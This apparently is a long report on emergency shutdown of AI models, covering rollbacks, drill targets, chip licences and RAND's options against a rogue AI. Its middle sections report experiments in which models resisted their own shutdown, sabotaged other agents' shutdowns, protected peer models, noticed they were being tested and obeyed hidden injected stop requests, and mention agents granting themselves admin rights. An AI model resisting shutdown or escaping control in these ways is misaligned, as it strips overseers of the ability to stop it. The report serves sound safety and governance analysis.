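A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, which depends on where in training the fault arose. OpenAI makes each update of this kind by training a base model further on example answers and ratings. In its account of the sycophancy episode, the company suspects that several changes in this later training combined to cause the problem, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The previous version had not gone through that training, so restoring it worked.

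If a model gained a dangerous ability in its original training, every version built on the same base would probably have it. A rollback would also leave any fault outside the model in place. For example, the earlier version would have had the same route out of OpenAI's test network in July, though a weaker model might not have found it.

O'Brien and colleagues allow for both possibilities. Their list includes withdrawing previous versions as well when it is unclear whether restoring one would solve the problem. In their scenario about the hijacked requests, the company does not restore any earlier model until it has tested whether that model would do the same.

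An earlier version may lack later safety fixes, even if it doesn't have the new fault. It may be vulnerable to an attack that the newer version resists, and attackers have had longer to study it. When OpenAI removed the sycophantic update, it also lost any improvements the update contained, and in another case these might include a safety fix. Developers can reduce this risk by putting filters and monitors outside the model, so that they protect whichever version is running. They should also run each new safety test on both the fallback and the current model.

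When the danger comes from what the current model can do, the best fallback may be a weaker model rather than the most recent version, even though it will disappoint customers. Anthropic's policy called for a replacement below the capability level that had caused concern.

### Timing targets

Published targets cover only parts of the process. OpenAI's 35-second limit applies to the execution stage for research jobs, and its responders have 30 minutes to decide whether an alert justifies a pause. California may issue official guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the creation of an expert panel there in September 2026. The panel is to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), and Gulf News reports that the panel's remit includes independent checks of whether emergency shutoffs work.

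The timetable below gives possible targets for the imaginary service with 1,000 copies and central storage. All times run from the decision to withdraw the model.

| Event | Earlier version already running on a tenth as many extra chips | Earlier version in storage | No earlier version fit to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers stop producing output | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
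| Partners' copies stop and agents' passes expire | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Measurements confirm the stop | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Essential customers have a model again | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | After repair and review |
| Full service returns | 90 minutes | 2 hours | After repair and review |

The first three rows are the same in every column because stopping a model does not require a replacement. Two minutes is a little over three times the delay OpenAI reports for research jobs, which seems a fair allowance for a larger public service. The 15-minute target assumes that agents' passes last ten minutes and that every partner has someone on duty. Another 15 minutes should be enough to send 3,000 test requests and check the list of instances.

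If the earlier version is already running, essential customers can move to it as soon as the routers redirect their requests. The other 900 copies take 30 minutes to load. Readmitting customers in four groups, at ten minutes per group, brings the total to 70 minutes. The target is 90 minutes, which allows 20 minutes for delays.

With the earlier version in storage, the first 100 copies load in just over three minutes. Staff then need perhaps 15 minutes to test them before essential customers return, so a 30-minute target leaves some room. Loading all 1,000 copies and readmitting customers takes 73 minutes, so a two-hour target allows for problems with a version that has not served customers recently. Keeping copies ready to run therefore mainly helps essential customers.

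If no earlier version is fit to use, the developer should set a condition for restoring service rather than a deadline, which would press staff to restart a model they had not repaired. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before redeployment, ideally with outsiders involved, and an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. Essential customers would have to rely on ordinary software or people in the meantime, so the developer should arrange this with them before an emergency.

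If OpenAI's 30-minute limits for alerting staff and for deciding also applied to this service, output would stop within 62 minutes of detection and confirmation would come within 90 minutes.

The two-hour target for returning to full service is much shorter than the 24 hours OpenAI needed for GPT-4o, but OpenAI was trying to avoid interrupting the service, while these targets allow it to stop. The figures for loading and readmission are still guesses, and a real company should replace them with its own measurements.

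### Drills and outside checks

A company can rehearse to find out whether it meets its targets. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for the most likely and most damaging events, and preparing general procedures for unforeseen faults. The plan should also name who decides when senior managers are asleep or unreachable.

A useful drill takes place on the live system at a time the responders do not know in advance. To limit disruption, the company could withdraw a version from 1% of its customers, move them to the fallback, and time each stage separately. It should rehearse a complete stop less often, since some faults appear only at full scale. The organisers should also include the parts most likely to go wrong:

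- The control plane is unavailable.
- A cloud partner receives the order at night.
- An agent holds a credential that nobody issued to it.
- A script keeps running after its agent has stopped.
- One copy of the model is missing from the official list.

The hidden copy is a particularly good test of verification. If responders announce that the model has stopped while that copy is still answering requests, the company learns that its checks don't work.

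A short run of successful drills is weak evidence that an emergency stop will work. If each drill independently had a 26% chance of failing, the chance of ten successes in a row would still be about 5% (0.74¹⁰). A company with ten straight successes therefore can't confidently rule out that a quarter of its emergency stops would fail. Automated tests on single copies can run thousands of times, but they won't reveal a fault that occurs only when every copy stops at once.

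CIOL notes that OpenAI has not yet released independent results for Control Room. It has also not said how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. An outside verifier could ask for all of this, along with the longest time a stop has taken, since an average stopping time can hide a copy that ran for another hour.

A verifier can also take some measurements without the developer's help. It could open ordinary accounts on the developer's service and on each cloud partner's, send a request every second during a drill, and record the last answer from the withdrawn version. Version labels may be wrong, so before the drill the verifier should ask both versions a fixed set of questions and learn to tell their answers apart.

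A verifier working inside the company could itself choose the time of the drill and hide the extra copy of the model. It could also compare server logs and attestation reports with the list of instances. But it depends on the developer for a complete list of machines, so while it can prove that a copy is still running, it can't rule out copies on machines it doesn't know about.

At least some drills should use a frontier model with an unfinished task, in an isolated environment. Such a model may respond to losing access by looking for another way to continue, which would make it harder to stop than a simple program that exits when its requests fail.

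## Whether AI models interfere with their own shutdown

A model with an unfinished task may have a reason to resist shutdown, because stopping would prevent it from finishing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't require the model to fear anything or value its own existence. But an agent that wants to serve people, and knows it may be wrong about what they want, also has a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the second reason outweighs the first.

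### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it is unsure of U, which may be negative. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

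Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

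The general result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the value of the better of the robot's two alternatives, acting or switching itself off. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and any chance of a human mistake makes acting better. In the uncertain example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, so it is better than acting only if e is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should bypass any human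 who errs more than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A very capable system might come to treat its operators in much the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

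The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human, which no training method guarantees. The argument that AI systems will resist shutdown has gaps too. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences. Survival may serve one goal and conflict with another, so the agent won't necessarily try to survive. Theory leaves the question open, and researchers have turned to experiments.

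### The Palisade experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American research group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

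Those rates fell sharply when the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The user had told the models to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it, without making clear which mattered more. The DeepMind team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure:

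| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive, which the threat of replacement should have brought out. However, 1,000 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

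Palisade's own clarified instructions had not removed all resistance, and when DeepMind tried them, it confirmed that they worked less well than its own. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again, and that Palisade found the lack of a robust explanation worrying in itself. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the models had apparently reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, and that clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning in one case. The commenter argued that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find useful. One of the investigators replied that following a specific task was enough to explain the results, without any general tendency towards self-preservation.

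DeepMind probably has the better explanation of why these models resisted shutdown. But the reason makes little difference to someone trying to stop a model in an emergency, since a model that continues because it misread its priorities is still running. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. Better-worded instructions help if the model is confused, but nobody can be sure they have worded them correctly for an emergency they didn't foresee.

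### When the shutdown is another agent's

Palisade's models had a task to finish, which gave them a motive to resist shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, removed that motive and tested whether 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that the models interfered in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of the control runs.

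etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the agents were told only to explore their environment, so they had no job that the shutdown would interrupt. Interference was more common when more agents took part or the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the other agent was a stranger or the setting presented shutdown as routine. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

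The agents almost completely stopped interfering when they were given an unrelated task. This is a reason not to apply the 38.3% figure to deployed agents, most of which have tasks to do. The agents behind that figure had little to attend to except the impending shutdown. However, the rate rose again when the agents' task triggered the shutdown. A company that makes one agent responsible for stopping others would create a similar situation.

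Two other studies also found that models behave differently when a second model is involved. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, told models only about their past dealings with another model, and some then protected it at the expense of their assigned goal, in up to 99% of cases. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a test of four models facing shutdown decisions. When the researchers mentioned a peer, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. The four models did not all behave alike, and the researchers classed one pattern as full compliance.

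*The Off-Switch Game* considers one robot, but *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* shows theoretically that agents which would each accept correction alone can resist it together when they respond to one another's choices. This is a reason for developers to test groups separately, since a thousand copies working together may not stop as readily as one agent.

### Stopping agents in the middle of coding work

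The newest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), uses recordings of agents working on ordinary programming tasks. The researchers cut each recording off at ten different points, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, two of them standard benchmarks and the third a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents. With seven models and six kinds of request, this made 63,000 trials.

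The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. Doubt about who sent the request can't explain all of these failures, because about 61% of those in the developers' conversations came after the model had verified the signature. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished.

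The researchers also ran a smaller version without signatures. In a further test, they hid 32 unauthorised stop requests per model in files and query results that the model read during its work. There, the correct response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
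|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for their operator were generally the easiest for an impostor to stop. Fable 5 ignored almost all the hidden requests but also nearly a quarter of the real ones. With a signature check it obeyed every real request, so some apparent resistance is reasonable caution about unsigned text. In the unsigned runs on this benchmark, models failed to stop more often when the request cited a token limit (31.1% of requests) than when it cited a human overseer (3.1%).

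Even a low failure rate is a problem when many agents have to stop. Suppose an operator sends a stop request to 1,200 agents, roughly the number in OpenAI's July test, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of ignoring it. The chance that all of them stop is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible and what makes it more or less common, but not how often it happens in deployed systems. Researchers often choose settings because they expect resistance there, and small changes in wording move the rate of resistance from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Thorstad adds that in Palisade's tests no significant harm would have followed if the model kept running, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

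Models may also realise they are being tested. In the DeepMind runs where Gemini had advance warning of a shutdown but didn't comply at once, it speculated in 89% of its reasoning transcripts that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Biyani and colleagues measured how recognisable their own tests were by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the developers' conversations, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The failure rate on the more realistic conversations fell between those on the two benchmarks, which is mildly reassuring, though the comparison is rough because the software and scoring differed.

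The tests could miss some kinds of resistance. *ShutdownMod* covers only how a model responds once a shutdown request has arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently. Agents have acted against real targets without permission in the Hugging Face break-in and in British government tests described in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), but neither was a test of shutdown.

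The average rate of resistance across ordinary sessions is also the wrong figure to use for an emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and that agents resist a stop in half of those sessions and in 0.5% of the others. The overall rate would be about 0.55%, but if operators mostly need the switch when a session has gone badly wrong, they would meet resistance about half the time.

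### Keeping the switch outside the model's permissions

A kill switch should not depend on the model's consent. In the off-switch game, requiring the human's approval for any action simplifies the problem, because the robot can then only wait for the human or switch itself off. The human keeps the final decision, however certain the robot is and whatever it wants.

The account that an agent runs under should not have permission to change, delay or turn off the programs that can stop it. The same applies to the monitors that raise the alarm and the credentials that authorise a restart. According to the Bulgarian report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, the Stuttgart and Oxford researchers similarly called for safety mechanisms that AI systems cannot bypass. OpenAI's Control Room already works this way for research jobs.

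The switch itself should also check the stop order's signature. A forged message might still make a model abandon its work, but it couldn't trigger the switch, and a model that rejected a genuine order couldn't block the shutdown. Operators can still ask an agent to stop first so that it can save its files, as long as separate software cuts it off after a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds.

Other agents should not be able to cancel or postpone a stop either. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that many companies are starting to use agents to supervise other agents. A supervising agent can usefully report a problem, but conventional software should carry out the stop.

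Thorstad argues that proposed methods of making agents accept shutdown would greatly reduce the agents' performance. An external switch avoids most of that loss because it leaves the model unchanged. But the protection it gives depends on what permissions an agent can obtain, and these may go beyond what its operator intended. In June, for example, OpenAI's agents made themselves server administrators. The switch should therefore run on separate machines with separate logins, and any attempt by an agent to reach it should trigger an immediate stop.

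## Reaching copies elsewhere through chips, power and networks

The switches described so far work through machines that a developer, its partners or a cooperative customer controls. None of them can recall published or stolen weights, and an agent that has copied its own weights to another machine may copy them again before anyone finds it.

Copying a one-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI gives its responders to rule out a false alarm. The copy then runs without the developer's safeguards. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, points out that only someone who controls the server can filter a model's inputs and outputs or monitor its behaviour. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges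 governments to make weights more secure as part of their preparations.

Once a model's weights have left the developer's control, shutting down a copy requires cutting off something it needs. Every copy needs chips and electricity, and it needs a network connection to do anything outside its building.

### How a chip licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a minor but essential job, such as sending data left or right at a junction, and does that job only while it has an allowance of use. It gets the allowance as follows:

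1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to a licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and a limited amount of use.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
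5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer works properly.

For example, if a licence covers a trillion operations and the block performs ten million a second, the licence lasts 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because the block requires a different number each time. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit number matches one from any earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after trillions of licences. Counting operations avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, which is a weak point of leases on weight keys. However, an owner who expects to be refused a new licence could stretch the remaining allowance by using the chip less. The authority would also have to limit how many licences it signs in advance, or owners could stockpile them.

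An off command would be simpler than a licence that must be renewed, but the chip's owner could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device, so refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. A chip in a shielded room with no internet connection would never receive an off command, but it would still use up its licensed allowance.

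### What the circuit would cost

Most of a security block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie relies on a published design of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus some for the other parts, a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. These are estimates, and Petrie reports no prototype or simulation.

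The large number of blocks is meant to stop an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Even if the attacker could disable each block without damage 99.9% of the time, about ten of the 10,000 attempts would fail, and a few faulty parts can ruin a chip's calculations. The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip.

That protection disappears if one successful attack unlocks every block, as it would if the blocks shared a design flaw or someone stole the authority's private key. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography and checks the licence against secret bits stored in the block. Giving different batches of chips different signing keys would also limit the damage from a theft.

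Petrie also concedes several practical problems. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate users' chips, and the blocks would complicate the chip's physical layout. Each renewal sends out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which may worry the operator of a closed network because someone could hide stolen information in them. Outsiders would need to inspect the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before they could trust the switch. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects well enough against tampering between design and production.

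The design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A copy of a frontier model may need only tens of chips, so a well-funded thief who unlocked 50 with great effort could run one copy. The licence would still prevent the thief from running thousands of copies.

### Stopping a model without stopping the chip

A chip licence doesn't distinguish between models. If a criminal rents licensed chips from an ordinary cloud company and loads stolen weights, the chips will run them. If the authority knew which chips were involved, it could refuse their next licence, but the cloud company could also stop the copy by closing the account. If nobody knew, the authority would have to choose between letting the copy run and stopping every licensed chip, including those used by hospitals and by the people looking for the copy.

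The forum post on GPU-level safety proposes that a chip load a model only if the model has a safety certificate, much as browsers check certificates for websites. Its author admits that nobody can yet reliably determine whether a model is safe, and suggests certifying instead that the file is the developer's unaltered original. That would also block harmless modified versions, so the author would apply the rule only to dangerously capable models. A blacklist of known files would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint, so the chip would need another way to recognise these models.

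*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a stricter version in which chips run only workloads that a verifier has approved and signed. It estimates that this would take two to five years and notes that the verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. Petrie leaves licences for particular weights to future work.

### Other designs for licensing chips

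The best-known earlier proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would put a hardened security module on each high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where required, its licence was current. CNAS says that much of the necessary technology is already on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, but that commercial versions of it are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip.

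*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a similar licence that gives each chip a budget of calculations. The proposals differ most in how often a chip needs approval:

| Proposal | What controls the chip | Renewal | Who approves | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | One security module | Periodic | Manufacturer or regulator | Parts exist; 18 months to 4 years of development |
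| Petrie | Thousands of security blocks | Every few days | Left open, perhaps a regulator or several countries | Paper design |
| Mark Nitzberg | A keep-alive signal to each chip | Every minute | "The authorities" | Suggestion in an interview |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A counter for calculations | When the budget runs out | National regulator or treaty body | Needs new hardware |

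Nitzberg's one-minute signal, which he described to Hall, would stop a chip far sooner than a licence lasting several days, but any network failure longer than a minute would also stop the chip. Petrie prefers licences that last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences to the site on a storage device. Shorter licences also require the authority to sign more often. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed its own signature, renewing twice a day would take about 230,000 signatures a second, and renewing every minute would take about 167 million a second.

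A delay of several days is too long when a copy is actively spreading. Licences of that length suit slower problems, such as smuggled chips or a stolen model that someone is running quietly.

Several parties could share control of the licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists multi-party control among the features that allied chip-producing countries could require. Under Petrie's design, a quorum would sign licences with a divided key, using the same arithmetic as for the key to a model. However, refusing to sign would affect everything those chips do, so the key-holders would need far stronger evidence than to stop one model.

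### Chips already sold

Chips without a security block cannot gain one later. A firmware update could instead add a weaker licence that uses their existing security hardware, and CNAS suggests this as an early step for exported chips. Petrie proposed such a design in earlier work but warns that physical attacks on a single point could defeat it. The owner would also have to install the update, and a thief has no reason to do so.

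Replacing the chips would take years. CNAS estimates that development alone would take 18 months to four years. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had the switch, older chips would still provide half of the computing power after 10 months and a tenth after about 33 months. Including development time, it would take roughly four to seven years for the older chips' share to fall to a tenth, before allowing for manufacturing delays.

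A tenth of the world's computing power would still be enough to run many copies of an unauthorised model. For example, a million old chips could run 20,000 copies if each copy needed 50 chips. Chip licences would therefore mainly limit how far such a model could grow as the old chips wore out.

Some of the technology has been demonstrated. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Fist (2024). But the demonstration did not show that a chip could withstand tampering by its owner.

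Congress is closer to requiring chips to reveal their location than to requiring an off-switch. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been illegally diverted (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The method could be inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, but the requirement would not make a diverted chip stop working.

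A server can check a chip's location fairly simply, by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel there and back faster than light. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Investigators could at least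 use location records to identify which building to visit.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia opposes any off-switch that someone other than the owner controls. In the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber calls such a switch a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. He points out that Nvidia's chips are also in medical scanners and systems that track aircraft, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. As a historical example, he cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

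CNAS replies that chip licences don't require secret monitoring or a back door. The owner would know about the licence when buying the chip, and the rules would apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which leaves out most of the devices on Reber's list. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) accepts that some hardware controls are undesirable but cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as one that protects its user.

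Reber's argument is stronger against a secret switch with a single key than against an open design with a divided key. A thief who stole the signing key could license forbidden chips but could not use it to switch off other people's chips. To do that, the attacker would have to stop the authority from issuing licences, perhaps by deleting its keys or cutting its network. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places, because losing every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it.

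Keeping those keys safe may be harder than the design assumes. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. Others said that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. Weak hardware security is a serious problem for a chip in an attacker's possession, but it matters less for the authority's own modules, which can stay in a guarded building.

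No technical design fully answers the political objection. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chips had any such function. If they did, whoever controlled the licences could threaten to close another country's data centres during a trade dispute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that rules built equally into every chip make it hard to single anyone out, whereas licences allow an authority to target a particular owner. This makes licences useful against a thief, but it also gives a government buying foreign chips good reason to worry about them.

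Nvidia does sell a switch that its customers control. Sentry, which it announced in September 2026, runs on a separate processor placed between an agent and its model. It can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a set boundary, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry needs supported hardware and enforces limits that the organisation using it sets. This is a sensible place to put a switch for a company's own agents, but someone running stolen weights could leave Sentry out.

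Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that the company would stop supplying a customer that was developing unsafe AI, after talking to it first, but he called the case hypothetical. The Straits Times carried the interview in October in *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. Refusing to sell new chips would not stop the chips the customer already has.

### Cutting the power or the network at one site

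If responders know which machines hold a copy, the simple local cut-off that Vermeer described to Hall may be enough, without special chips. Finding those machines and someone entitled to disconnect them is usually the difficult part.

Cutting the network leaves a copy running but stops it from sending instructions elsewhere, if responders have found every connection, including wireless and satellite links. Cutting the power stops the copy, but backup generators can keep a data centre running after the electricity company disconnects it, so the site operator normally has to help. Unless there is a risk of immediate harm inside the building, it makes sense to isolate the machines first, save evidence from their memory and then turn them off. Responders must also remove or secure the stored weights, or someone can start the copy again.

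A single copy is hard to find from its electricity use. If it ran on 50 chips that used about a kilowatt each, including cooling, it would use 50 kilowatts, or 0.05% of the supply to a 100-megawatt data centre. Investigators would more likely find it from its network traffic, a suspicious account or a tip. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who or what was responsible.

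Local cuts also have to keep pace with the copying. If the number of copies doubles every day, responders must remove more than half of them each day to make the total fall. If they removed 990 of 1,000 copies and then stopped looking, the remaining ten would number 1,280 a week later. A shortage of suitable chips would probably slow the spread of a large model well before that, but smaller models could spread more easily.

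### RAND's worldwide options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the US government. Vermeer examines an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight the rogue system, and finds none of them reliable.

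An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space would damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how well it would work without setting one off. A worldwide effect might take hundreds of detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for the start of a war and retaliate. Even if they did not, people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to survive and to fight whatever remained of the AI. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

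Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it could still disrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of essential industries. No single government commands all the companies that carry internet traffic, and the network has so many alternative routes that Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect it physically and completely in time to help. Disabling the domain name system might be easier, but it would cut off most people without necessarily stopping an AI, which could store numerical addresses and use them directly.

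Even a successful internet shutdown would leave the existing copies running, and people would have to organise removing them without the internet. Thinh Nguyen's view that only an internet shutdown could guarantee a stop is therefore too optimistic about what a shutdown would achieve. If chips depended on online licences by then, the licences on the defenders' own chips would also start to expire.

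The AI tools come in two forms. Digital vermin, as Vermeer calls them, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A hunter/killer AI would track down copies and delete them. Both would need to break into other people's computers and could damage systems unrelated to the incident. Defenders would ideally build a kill switch into the vermin, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them.

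A hunter/killer AI has a similar problem, because limits that keep it under human control may make it too weak to win. One advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. I find it hard to see why people who had lost control of one AI would trust a new self-spreading one built in a hurry.

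The paper leaves out local power cuts and network isolation because it covers only measures with worldwide reach. Vermeer says that when responders can identify specific targets, options such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse. Many countries could make such cuts at once if they had planned them together beforehand. Each would need to know which sites had enough chips to run a copy, who could disconnect them at night, and which hospitals or emergency services depended on the same machines.

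## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

Nobody has tried any of the worldwide measures that RAND studied, but the US government has used a letter to cut off all users' access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and customers had lost access to both by about 10 p.m.

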